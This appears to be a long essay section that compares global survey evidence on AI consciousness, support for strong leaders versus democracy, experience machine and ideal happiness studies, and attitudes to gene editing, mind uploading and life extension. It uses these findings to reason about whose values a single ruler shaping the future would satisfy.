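The widest recent survey on AI and consciousness, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, collected answers from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. About one in three believed their AI might be conscious, and 36% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

A third is less than it sounds, because "might be" is easy to agree with. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants across five experiments imagined future systems that nobody could tell apart from humans by their behaviour, appearance or functioning. On average, they still attributed very low levels of consciousness to these systems. By contrast, research from the University of Waterloo found in 2024 that most people attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. These results conflict less than they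 seem to, because a person who gives a machine 5 points out of 100 could count as a believer in one study and a sceptic in another.

People in different countries may disagree less about future machines than about present ones. *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* describes a study of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants' views on whether today's AI is conscious differed by country, but their expectations about future AI were more alike. They judged today's systems mostly by whether AI seems to have experiences. For future systems, they relied more on whether it seems able to plan and act, which a machine could do without feeling anything.

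There is less evidence about whether people think AI systems deserve protection. In experiments, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, found that describing an AI as sentient led people to give it more moral consideration, and generally changed their reactions more than describing it as autonomous did. The regular surveys on the subject are American. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared two 2024 versions of one of them, the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey. A nationally representative sample gave substantially different answers from people recruited through Prolific, a website many researchers use to find participants. Comparisons of volunteers from several countries therefore need considerable caution, since the choice of sample can matter this much within one country.

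*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and the public how people should treat such systems, also took its public sample from the United States. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* cites older surveys from Japan, China and Thailand in which only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots. But those surveys were about robots in general, and nobody has a good worldwide estimate of how many people would protect a machine they were sure could suffer.

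### What a ruler loses for others by leaving minds out

Most of the beings in a large future may not be human. Insects already vastly outnumber people, and a computer that could run one digital mind could presumably copy it many times. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) argues for extending moral consideration to vast numbers of animals and artificial minds. He says Western philosophers first set the requirements for moral consideration too high and underestimated which beings could meet them, then gradually corrected both errors. A ruler who took power partway through that process could stop it, excluding any beings he didn't already think mattered.

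A ruler who counts only humans might create a future with 1 trillion happy people and 99 trillion digital workers, who design the houses and run the hospitals, without ever asking whether the workers feel anything. If they do, the value captured by people with linear values depends on how much weight they give a digital mind relative to a human, as the table shows. In the table, each person's ideal is the same population with every worker living as well as the humans, and extinction has a value of zero.

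| Weight of a digital mind (human = 1) | Workers' lives are neutral | Workers' lives are slightly bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | −9% |

("Slightly bad" means that each worker's life is a tenth as bad as a human's life is good.)

Even someone who gives a digital mind only a hundredth of a human's weight loses half the value. Anyone who gives it slightly more than a tenth would prefer extinction if the workers' lives are slightly bad, although every human in this future is happy. Diminishing returns might soften the losses in the middle column, because some people could consider a trillion happy people nearly enough. Diminishing returns would help less with the last column, since someone can think there are enough happy people and still mind every additional victim.

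The same could happen with animals. If the ruler who loves wilderness planted forests on his empty planets and stocked them with wildlife, he would also be spreading hunger, parasites and predators. Someone who gives wild animals a lot of moral weight might think it better to leave the planets as bare rock.

Many people would make the opposite complaint, about a ruler who includes too much. If he believes that digital minds are conscious and spends 99% of all resources on making them happy, a person who thinks they feel nothing will consider those resources wasted. If that person's values are linear in resources, the future achieves about 1% of the value they think possible. Others would accept that insects can feel but still think it wasteful to set aside planets for them. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three recent books, argues that the books' principles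 look radical at face value, although the steps they recommend for now are fairly conservative. A ruler who took such principles literally could decide that the interests of enough insects outweigh those of humanity, and no voter or court could stop him.

Even good AI advisers may not be able to settle this dispute with facts. According to the same review, we don't know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it. And if many people value humans simply for being human, proof that a machine can suffer would change how they think it should be treated, but it wouldn't make them willing to share the galaxies equally with it.

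Compromise is easier on suffering than on resources. If the ruler in the table used some resources to make sure that no worker's life was bad, a person who gives digital minds full weight would go from −9% to 1%, and a sceptic would lose only those resources. Getting that person much above 1% would take far more, because the workers would need good lives, with time and resources that the sceptic wants for humans.

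## Comparing views on rule by one strong leader

Some people would mind a ruler deciding everything alone even if they liked each of his decisions, such as giving every digital worker a good life and leaving the sceptics plenty of galaxies. They think the people who live in a future should choose it. Suppose the nurse attributes a tenth of the value of her ideal future to its inhabitants having chosen it. A ruler who built exactly the same towns, with equally happy families, would then achieve 90% of that value. If she instead thinks an imposed good life is worth only half as much as a chosen one, he would achieve 50%, and filling more planets would not raise that share.

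Someone who opposes rule by any one person wouldn't want to be the ruler herself. If she gained total control, she would give most of it away, because her ideal future is one that she doesn't decide. Nobody has measured how many people hold this view, but surveys about democracy measure something fairly close.

### Four ways of governing a country

WVS interviewers describe four political systems and ask whether each is a very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad way to govern the respondent's country. The four systems are:

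- "Having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections"
- rule by experts, who would make whatever decisions they consider best in place of the government
- "Having the army rule the country"
- "Having a democratic political system"

The political scientists Calvert Jones and Michael Cowan combined answers from dozens of countries between 2017 and 2022. Good Authority's *Autocracy or democracy?* (2025) reports that they found 86% of people called democracy a good system and 51% said the same of rule by a strong leader.

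In 2025, diaNEOsis found that 17.7% of Greeks approved of a strong leader, about twice as many as in 2017, while 14.5% approved of army rule and 25.5% of rule by experts. Approval of democracy had fallen by 7 points but was still around 90%. *Searching for the Democratic Disconnect* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026) covers eight European countries between 1996 and 2022. On average, 91.9% of people approved of democracy and more than one in five approved of a strong leader, with the highest averages in Belgium (37%) and France (29.5%). Views differed more consistently by education than by age or sex. In Belgium in 2009, support for a strong leader was 23 points lower among people with a higher education than among those without one.

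Pew Research Center uses a different question, about a leader who "can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts". It doesn't mention elections, so respondents may imagine a leader whom voters could remove. Pew's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that median approval across 24 countries in 2023 was 77% for representative democracy, 70% for citizens voting directly on laws, 58% for rule by experts, 26% for a strong leader and 15% for military rule. About two-thirds of Indians approved of a strong leader, up from the 55% reported by BusinessMirror (2017). Support for a strong leader rose in eight of the 22 countries with earlier figures and fell in four, including Italy. De Simone and colleagues found a rise of 17.5 points in Italy, but over a longer period, so both results may be right.

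Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) found that approval of a strong leader, military rule or both ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India across 24 countries. The FST between these two extremes is about 0.60, almost three times the figure for Brazil and China on whether farm animals feel pain as humans do. However, few supporters of strong rule seem to be pressing for it. When interviewers asked people to say in their own words what would improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it.

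### Approving of both

In Jones and Cowan's results, 44% of people approved of both democracy and a strong leader, slightly more than the 42% who approved of democracy alone. Respondents rate each system separately, so they can approve of both. On Pew's questions, only 23% did. The two surveys cover different countries, and the wording probably matters too. Pew describes democracy as a system in which elected representatives decide what becomes law, which is hard to combine with a leader who ignores parliament.

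Jones and Cowan found that people who knew less about democracy were more likely to approve of both democracy and autocracy, as were people who valued obedience and order. In an experiment, they gave some respondents short definitions of the two systems, which made them less likely to approve of both.

Other people's support for a strong leader changes with the party in power. The Fulcrum reports that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favour an unrestrained leader in 2011, when Barack Obama was president, and that the pattern had reversed by 2017, under Donald Trump. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) describes a similar shift in later surveys. Few people in either party wanted a rule-bending leader while Joe Biden was president, but more Republicans did after Trump returned.

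The results of forced-choice polls vary greatly with the options given. *Nearly half of Romanians would accept authoritarian regime that ensured order, stability* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that 46.3% of Romanians would accept an authoritarian regime if it brought more order and stability, while 47.2% preferred democracy even with more conflict.

### What people mean by democracy

Someone can consistently approve of both systems if they think democracy means people obeying their rulers. In another part of the WVS, respondents rate how essential various features are to democracy, including free elections, civil rights, people obeying their rulers, and religious authorities having the final say on what the laws mean. In a 2019 article that De Simone and colleagues cite, Kirsch and Welzel call the last two features authoritarian notions of democracy, along with the army taking over from an incompetent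 government. They found such notions widespread in many countries where large majorities say they support democracy, but weaker where people held what Welzel calls *emancipative values*, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group.

In Indonesia, where 77% of people approve of a strong leader or military rule, only 47% told Pew Research Center that it is important for opposition parties to operate freely, compared with 93% in Sweden.

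There is also evidence of broad agreement. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, cite their own earlier finding that people in different countries understand democracy mainly as free elections and civil liberties. Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026), in *Elections Without Constraints?*, asked people in 32 countries to rate how democratic invented countries were. Free elections and free speech raised the ratings much more than limits on the leader's power did, and a good economy raised them a little. So most people may agree that a democracy needs elections but disagree about what else it needs.

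Researchers can avoid the word "democracy" by asking about specific principles, but people in different countries may read those questions differently too. De Simone and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people this way in 2025. They asked whether people agreed that the universal right to vote must be questioned when so many voters are poorly informed. An appendix by Martini and Marzi implies that average agreement was 7.7 out of 10 in Hungary and 3.8 in Germany. In Hungary, answers to this question were almost unrelated to support for a free press or independent courts, which suggests that many Hungarians read it differently. The researchers left it out of their main scale.

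### Whether young people are abandoning democracy

In 2016, the political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that people in rich democracies, especially the young, were losing their attachment to democracy. Their best-known figures come from a WVS question about how important it is to live in a democracy, rated from 1 to 10. Among Americans born before the Second World War, 72% chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980.

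A gap like this could be an *age effect*, which fades as people get older, or a *cohort effect*, a lasting difference between generations. Foa and Mounk argued for a cohort effect by comparing people who were young at different times. In 1995, 16% of Americans in their late teens or early twenties called democracy a bad system for their country, compared with 24% of those about the same age in 2011.

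Erik Voeten replied that counting only the 10s exaggerates the gap, since many people who didn't choose 10 chose 8 or 9, and the average scores of young and old are much closer. Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel replied that young people had been less enthusiastic about democracy in earlier decades too, so an age effect probably explained much of the gap.

Later evidence mostly supports the critics, at least in Europe. De Simone and colleagues found no clear decline in support for democracy in their eight countries. People under 35 were generally a little less supportive than older people, but the differences were often small enough to be due to chance, except in the United Kingdom. Younger people were less keen on a strong leader than older people in Belgium and France, but more keen in the United Kingdom, by about 11 points in 2022. Younger people scored slightly lower overall on the 2025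 questions about specific principles. Brunkert, Puranen and colleagues (2025), in *The democracy falling narrative*, compared surveys taken 20 to 25 years apart in EU countries and found no shift in public opinion that could explain the rise of right-wing populist parties.

Foa and Mounk have a better case in the United States, where the gap between generations is much wider than in Europe. Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans under 30 approved of a strong leader or military rule, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. But in Greece, Japan and South Korea, older people were more likely to approve.

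So the claim that young people in general are abandoning democracy looks wrong. Jones and Cowan's figures give more reason to worry about a shift among people of all ages. Since the mid-1990s, the share who approve of democracy and reject a strong leader has fallen from around 60% to 42%, while the share who approve of both has risen from about 30% to 44%. The WVS hasn't covered the same countries in every wave, which could explain some of this change, but probably not all.

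### What people would give up elections for

Chu and colleagues tested how much people value democracy by running a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. About 1,000 people in each of six countries (Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States) saw three pairs of imaginary countries and said which country in each pair they would rather be born and grow up in. The descriptions covered ten features, including how leaders come to power, how safe the country is and how rich the respondent would be there.

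People were 14 to 21 percentage points more likely to choose a country with free and fair elections than one with an alternative such as military coups or hereditary rule. Living somewhere very safe rather than very dangerous raised the likelihood by 21 points. Civil liberties and being richer than most people each raised it by 12 points, and a leader who must respect parliament and the courts raised it by only 7. People generally preferred a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them, but they wouldn't give up elections for wealth or good health care.

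Neundorf and colleagues recruited more than 35,000 people through Facebook and Instagram for a similar experiment in 32 countries, half of them autocracies. People again put free elections first and cared less about limits on the leader's power, especially when the alternative was a prosperous economy.

Chu and colleagues found little difference between their six countries, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that Indians are far more likely than Americans to approve of a strong leader. Online samples may explain part of the discrepancy, because they tend to miss the poorest and least educated people. Another possibility is that many Indians who approve of a strong leader imagine one they have elected. If so, people in different countries agree more about strong leaders than their ratings suggest, and fewer of them would be content with a ruler nobody chose.

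A ruler with advanced machines could offer people a great deal in exchange for giving up elections. Chu and colleagues cite an experiment in the United States, France and Brazil, in which people preferred a country without free elections only if it at least tripled their income. The ruler could provide that and safe streets too, but so could a democracy with the same machines, so people who still had elections would have no reason to give them up. The experiments are therefore better evidence that many people would tolerate such a ruler once he had taken elections away than that they would choose him.

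### A leader on one's own side

People who approve of a strong leader presumably have a particular kind of leader in mind. PsyPost's *Millions of Americans support arresting president’s critics and suspending Congress, survey suggests* describes a 2025 survey which found that a third of American adults would trade democracy for a leader who shared their values and interests. Another PsyPost article reports that only 15% agreed strongly that having a strong leader was more important than having a democracy. The two figures may count agreement differently, but shared values seem to matter a lot. Chu and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which some voters were willing to give up democratic principles to keep their own party in power.

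The WVS question is also about governing one country. A bad national leader eventually dies or loses power, and in the meantime some people can move abroad. If one actor decided the future for everyone, nobody could move away, and that actor's rule might never end. An Ipsos poll of American adults from October 2026 came closer to describing such a ruler, though still only a national one. Ipsos defined authoritarian government as one whose leaders have little accountability, control government institutions and can stay in office without a set time limit. *Ipsos Poll Finds 18% of U.S. Adults Favor Authoritarian Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 81% preferred democracy.

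Even the 18% may not want the same ruler. A devout American and a secular one could both favour authoritarian government, each assuming the leader would be on their side. Each might prefer democracy to the other's choice of leader.

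## Comparing ideals of happiness and real experience

Most people would presumably want life to be happy no matter who held power. But they could disagree about how happy it should be, and whether happiness is worth as much when it comes from events that never happened.

In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment to test whether people care about anything beyond how their lives feel. He asked whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, while it seemed to you that you were making a friend or writing a great novel. In his 1989 version, you would plug in for the rest of your life and forget having chosen to. Friendly beings from another galaxy would run machines for everybody, so nobody would need you outside.

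Nozick's target was *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If hedonism is right, you would be better off in the machine, because it offers more pleasure. Nozick expected most people to refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, most plausibly because contact with it is good for them. It doesn't work as a strict proof, because most people value wealth too, and it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake.

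To judge a one-actor future, we need to know whether people who refuse the experience machine are expressing a value, or just a fear of breakdowns or a dislike of change. We don't need to settle whether hedonism is true, because a woman who wants a real life gets less of what she values if the ruler puts her in the machine, even if hedonists are right about what is good for her.

### Who would plug in

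The philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 people Nozick's original question about the experience machine and reported in 2014 that only 16% would plug in. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) used a shorter version of the question, and 71% of respondents said they would not plug in.

Many people refused the machine for reasons that had little to do with valuing reality. About a third of the refusals in Weijers's study came from people who had ignored part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% came from people who thought it would be depressing to leave the tank every two years, as the 1974 version requires, which is an objection a hedonist could share. Philosophers don't seem to be better at following the instructions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers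 who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

Hindriks and Douven also offered people less invasive options, including a pill that produces the experiences. Someone who refuses the machine but would take the pill is objecting to tanks and electrodes rather than to unreal pleasure.

Another possible explanation is *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested for it by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and then to choose whether to leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 50% when it was a millionaire's life in Monaco. If people simply wanted reality, far more should have left for Monaco. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn’t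 Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that habit and aversion to risk may explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

Weijers noticed that the reversed case has the same flaw, since people in it are used to the machine. He therefore asked 82 people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and now had to choose one for good. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had been in the machine. This time 54.5% recommended the machine.

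Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that Boris's two lives were not equally pleasant. Someone may care about reality and still think that a much happier life in the machine is better overall. De Brigard's results fit this view, because many more people chose the machine over prison than over Monaco. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Seventy-three chose reality, and seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Only one of the 73 said that the choice makes no difference, as a consistent hedonist would.

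I find this convincing evidence that most of Rowland's participants gave reality some weight, but weak evidence of how much. When two lives are equally happy, even the slightest preference for reality is enough to decide between them. The answers about the first Boris suggest that around half of people would give up reality for enough extra pleasure, though nobody has measured how much extra they would need.

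These were small experiments, and none compared countries. No test of the machine on a non-Western sample seems to have been published, so we can't tell whether people in Cairo or Bangkok would answer as these participants did. The answers may also change with time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people might stop preferring reality as virtual reality becomes more familiar.

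### How much happiness people want

Surveys about ideal happiness cover much more of the world. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people to choose their own levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100. For happiness, 100 meant only happiness and no sadness ever. The larger of their two studies had 5,650 participants in 27 countries. An online survey company recruited them, rather than universities.

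In most countries, the average ideal was between 70 and 80. In the smaller study, of 2,392 people in nine countries and territories, more than a third chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. Even when the question set no upper limit, people's ideal IQ averaged about 123, and their median ideal lifespan was 120 years when they imagined a pill that gave eternal youth. Only 29% wanted to live forever.

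Hornsey and colleagues predicted that people would choose less in places shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, traditions that treat good and bad as parts of one changing whole. They did, but only slightly. Across the 27 countries, the average was about 72 in those places and 78 elsewhere, and the type of culture explained only about 3% of the variation among individuals. The gap was wider for lifespan with eternal youth, where the median was 100 years in those places and 150 elsewhere. A habit of avoiding the ends of scales can't explain that gap, because people wrote in their own number of years.

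People in the two kinds of culture didn't differ reliably in what they wanted for their society, such as morality, equal opportunity and low crime. That is mildly encouraging, since a ruler shapes a whole society.

Some people may also choose 75 rather than 100 because they want their feelings to fit what happens. Someone who wants to grieve when a friend dies couldn't do so in a life of unbroken happiness. Others may have more practical reasons. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, by Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, mentions research on people who are wary of happiness because they think it invites misfortune or makes a person worse. A ruler could show these people that their factual beliefs were wrong, but he couldn't do that for someone who thinks grief is the right response to a death.

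Krys and colleagues used a different question, developed by the psychologist Ed Diener. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how satisfied with life an "ideal or perfect person" would be. Among about 13,000 people in 49 countries, 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only around 15% chose the maximum. In Germany, 86% thought the ideal was to be at least very happy, while in Bhutan 81.5% chose a lower rating.

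The difference between north-western Europe and the rest of the world is 0.94 points on the nine-point scale. The article reports this as 1.93 standard deviations, but that figure is based on country averages alone. Individuals within a typical country have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so measured against individuals, the difference is only a little over half a standard deviation, and the answers of the two populations overlap by nearly four-fifths.

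*Family First* (Krys, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) gives the averages for each country, from which we can calculate that r, the between-country share, is about 0.15. Countries therefore differ more on ideal happiness than on Schwartz's ten values, but much less than on religious practice.

Which countries want the most happiness depends heavily on the question, as these results show:

| Country | Ideal levels for oneself (0–100), Hornsey and colleagues | Ideal life satisfaction (1–9), Krys and colleagues |
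| --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | 84.4 | 7.3 |
| Indonesia | 81.7 | 5.9 |
| United States | 81.4 | 6.6 |
| Germany | 72.2 | 7.9 |
| Japan | 71.1 | 5.3 |
| South Korea | 64.4 | 5.9 |

Germans look moderate in one study and close to the maximum in the other, and Indonesians do the reverse. The correlation between the two studies is only about 0.27 across the 19 countries and territories they share. The first column covers health and freedom as well as happiness, which may explain part of the mismatch. The phrase "ideal or perfect person" may explain more of it. A devout Indonesian might picture someone humble and obedient to God and give that person a middling satisfaction score, while hoping to be very happy himself.

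Religion does seem to matter. *A Cross-cultural Study On the Association Between Societal Conditions and the Idealization of Happiness* (Lou, Haas and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to the same kind of question from 11,170 people in 43 countries. Of 18 features of a country, including wealth, political rights, disease and natural disasters, religiosity best predicted how much happiness people thought ideal. People in more religious countries chose lower levels, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.52. One explanation is that believers put duty to God first, or expect perfect happiness only after death. But religious countries also tend to be less WEIRD, and when Lou and colleagues put both factors into one model, they could hardly separate the effects.

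### Happy families

Satisfaction with one's own life may be the wrong thing to ask about. In *Family First*, the 12,819 participants also rated how happy the ideal person's family would be. The average was higher for the family than for the person in 48 of the 49 countries, and practically equal in Ghana. The preference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was more uniform than most findings about values, with differences between countries accounting for only about 2% of the variation in it.

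A father who wants his daughter to be happy wouldn't get what he wants from an experience machine that gave him only a convincing illusion of her happiness. If she had a machine of her own, she would be happy, but he would still be spending his days with a simulation of her, which may not be what he means by family.

People also differ in what they mean by happiness. *Happiness around the world* (Gardiner, Lee et al., 2020) compared two questionnaires, using answers from 15,368 people in 63 countries. The American one asks whether people are happier than their peers. The Japanese one asks about harmony with others, freedom from worry and being about as happy as everyone else. The American questionnaire gave more coherent results in countries culturally closer to the United States, while cultural closeness to the United States made no difference to how coherent the Japanese one's results were.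 Both were least reliable in Africa and the Middle East, where people may have ideas of happiness that neither covers.

Most of this evidence comes from students. They made up 86% of Lou's participants and about 83% of those in *Family First*, and Gardiner's team also recruited from universities. The study by Hornsey and colleagues is the main exception. In their data, older people wanted somewhat more of each good thing, so student samples may make people look slightly more moderate than they are. Lou and Krys also appear to have drawn their samples from the same project, so their findings don't independently confirm each other.

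### Towns or tanks

Imagine two rulers with the same resources. One wants as much pleasure as possible. The other wants *authentic lives*, in which people have real friends, do things that really happen and know the truth about their situation.

At first they would spend the money in much the same way, because curing depression or ending hunger makes life more pleasant without making it less real. Most people in Hornsey's surveys would presumably welcome these changes too, since someone whose happiness is at 50 and whose ideal is 75 has no reason yet to object to a ruler aiming for 100.

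The agreement ends once ordinary suffering is gone. A town then looks wasteful to the ruler who wants pleasure, because streets, gardens and journeys use a lot of energy for the enjoyment they produce, and a tank can produce more enjoyment with less energy. If the same resources could support either 1 billion people in towns, with 10 units of pleasure each, or 100 billion people in tanks, with 20 units each, the total would be 10 billion units in the towns and 2,000 billion in the tanks.

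How much value other people would capture depends on what they think a unit of pleasure in a tank is worth. The table assumes that their values are linear:

| Worth of a unit of pleasure in a tank (in a town = 1) | Value captured if the ruler builds towns | Value captured if the ruler builds tanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 20% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

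Someone who thinks life in a tank is only half as good would still choose the tanks, because they contain so much more pleasure. That person would choose the towns only if they discounted unreal pleasure by more than 99.5%. Anyone who thinks life in a tank is worse than no life at all would prefer extinction to the tanks.

We can't tell from the experiments which row most people belong in. Everyone below the top row would have chosen reality in Rowland's version, where the two lives were equally happy. Weijers's participants were choosing for one man, Boris, and people who would put him in a machine might still be horrified by a universe of tanks. Wanting only moderate happiness doesn't show which row someone belongs in either, since a person could want each life to be at 75 and also want as many lives as possible.

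Diminishing returns would help the hedonists more than their opponents. A hedonist who thinks a billion happy people is nearly enough would lose little if the ruler built towns. But if the ruler built only tanks, someone who gives unreal pleasure no weight would get nothing, even if a few real towns would have satisfied her. The ruler could fix much of this by setting aside 1% of his resources for towns, and he would lose about 1% of what he values.

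The ruler could also let everyone choose whether to enter a tank. This would be fairer than forcing people into tanks or banning the tanks, and a ban would be hard on people with incurable pain. But the ruler would still decide what life outside was like. De Brigard's participants split evenly between staying in the machine and leaving it when the alternative was life in Monaco, but nearly all stayed when the alternative was prison. A ruler who wanted people in the tanks could get most of them to choose that by neglecting the towns.

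## Comparing views on enhancement, mind uploading, longer lives and space settlement

A person in an experience machine is still an ordinary human being, but a ruler who controlled four other technologies could decide what kinds of beings exist and where they live. *Enhancement* means improving healthy people's bodies or minds, for instance by making them more intelligent. *Mind uploading* means copying or moving a person's mind from their brain to a computer. *Life extension* means slowing or stopping ageing so that people live much longer. *Space settlement* means living away from Earth permanently.

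### Treating disease and improving healthy people

Funk, Tyson and colleagues (2020), in *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally, but Most Support Gene Editing*, report a Pew Research Center survey of representative samples in 20 countries and territories. Interviewers asked whether it would be appropriate, or a misuse of technology, to change a baby's genes for each of three purposes. The median share who answered "appropriate" was 70% for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60% for reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life, and 14% for making the baby more intelligent. These are the percentages in nine of the places:

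| Place | Treat a disease | Reduce a risk | Raise intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 74 | 72 | 64 |
| Malaysia | 63 | 59 | 44 |
| Taiwan | 78 | 72 | 31 |
| Singapore | 68 | 61 | 29 |
| Brazil | 73 | 67 | 27 |
| United States | 66 | 57 | 17 |
| Spain | 88 | 77 | 16 |
| Germany | 70 | 49 | 9 |
| Japan | 57 | 47 | 8 |

Across all 20 places, r is about 0.03 for treating disease and 0.12 for raising intelligence. Excluding India halves the figure for intelligence. Indians favour the two purposes almost equally, while Spaniards are 72 points more favourable to treating disease than to raising intelligence. On raising intelligence, the FST between India and Japan is 0.34, well above the FST between Brazil and China on the pain of farm animals.

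The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, argues in *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies* that "change a baby's genetic characteristics" sounds like healing a sick child, when the procedure would alter an embryo. The questions also didn't mention that parents can often avoid passing on a disease by having doctors screen embryos instead. A median of 63% of the same respondents called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, which is hard to reconcile with 70% approving of its use. Support for treatment may therefore be less firm than it looks. Opposition to raising intelligence is probably firmer, since that question doesn't make people think of a sick child.

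The interviews took place between October 2019 and March 2020, and none were in Africa. Opinion may have changed since then, but generational change alone wouldn't have changed it much, because younger and older adults gave similar answers about intelligence.

The average ideal IQ in Hornsey's surveys was well above normal, so people don't seem to object to high intelligence itself. They may object to the risk of editing genes, or to parents choosing for a child. A safe procedure would remove only the first objection. Other people may worry about whose idea of improvement would prevail. Funk and colleagues describe separate interviews in which some people in Malaysia and Singapore worried that parents would westernise their children by giving them blond hair and blue eyes. A ruler who enhanced everyone would face the same complaint on a much larger scale.

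### Mind uploading

The best-known experiments on mind uploading come from the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo's group. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people, all in the United States or Finland. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy the work of each cell to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated his action, for example by saying whether it was irresponsible or should be illegal.

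In all four studies, people with high purity scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire condemned the scientist more, and science fiction fans condemned him less. Sensitivity to sexual disgust predicted condemnation in both studies that tested it in full. Religious people were more critical in the American sample, but in Finland religion made no difference once the researchers took moral foundations into account. People who feared death were more approving. Reactions didn't depend on whether the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, which suggests people were reacting to the transfer itself.

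Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group keeps finding a link between sexual disgust and views on mind uploading but cannot explain it. These traits leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The best models accounted for about a third of the variation in people's judgements, and the figure was 9% in the largest study, which recruited 303 Finns through student associations.

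*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) gave a similar story to 1,007 native English speakers online. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.6 among people who believed death is the end, 4.2 among the unsure and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt their life mattered in the universe approved somewhat less. The overall average was close to the middle of the scale, but about two-thirds of participants were atheists or agnostics, so a globally representative sample would probably approve less.

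Egyptians score much higher than the Irish on purity, so they might condemn uploading more, but these studies didn't compare the two countries.

Approval may also depend on the alternative. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* found that favourable views had become more common and that more people than before would upload if their body were dying. But someone who would upload to avoid death doesn't necessarily want software to replace humanity. They may also be wrong to think uploading would save them, since it wouldn't if the upload had no experiences or were only a copy. People who agree that survival is good could therefore still disagree about whether uploading counts as survival.

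### Longer lives

How long people want to live depends heavily on the condition they expect to be in. In Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025), 8,750 American adults, who were not promised good health, chose the age they would like to reach, and only 29% wanted to live to 100 or beyond. *People Support Living Longer If It Means Remaining Healthy* describes an earlier survey of 1,000 Americans who chose between 85, 120, 150 and an unlimited number of years. When offered a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, 65% chose 85. When offered both, 80% wanted at least 120 years, and 42% wanted no limit.

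Other research fits this pattern. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* reports that 64% of Americans would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. Medical Xpress' *People say they want to live longer* (2017) summarises interviews with older people from three cultures, who were reluctant to name an age they wanted to live to and wanted more years only if they stayed healthy.

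The widest comparison is *The Global Longevity Survey* (2024), which the Oxford Longevity Project ran with Roundglass, a wellbeing company. Of the 14,000 adults surveyed in 25 countries, 37% said they would want to live forever, 37% said they would not and the rest were undecided. The share who said yes was 55% in India, 54% in Egypt, 53% in South Africa, 48% in China and 45% in Brazil, compared with 26% in Finland, 23% in Denmark and 16% in Japan.

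These figures don't fit well with Hornsey's finding that people want shorter lives in places shaped by traditions such as Hinduism and Confucianism, since India came first in the longevity survey and China fourth. One possible reason is that Hornsey's participants imagined a pill that kept them young, while many in the longevity survey may have pictured endless old age. That could explain the low figures in Japan, but it makes the high figures in India harder to explain, unless respondents there were thinking of something more like an afterlife. Samples of 500 people in most countries, matched to the population only by age and sex, may also have missed many poor and rural people.

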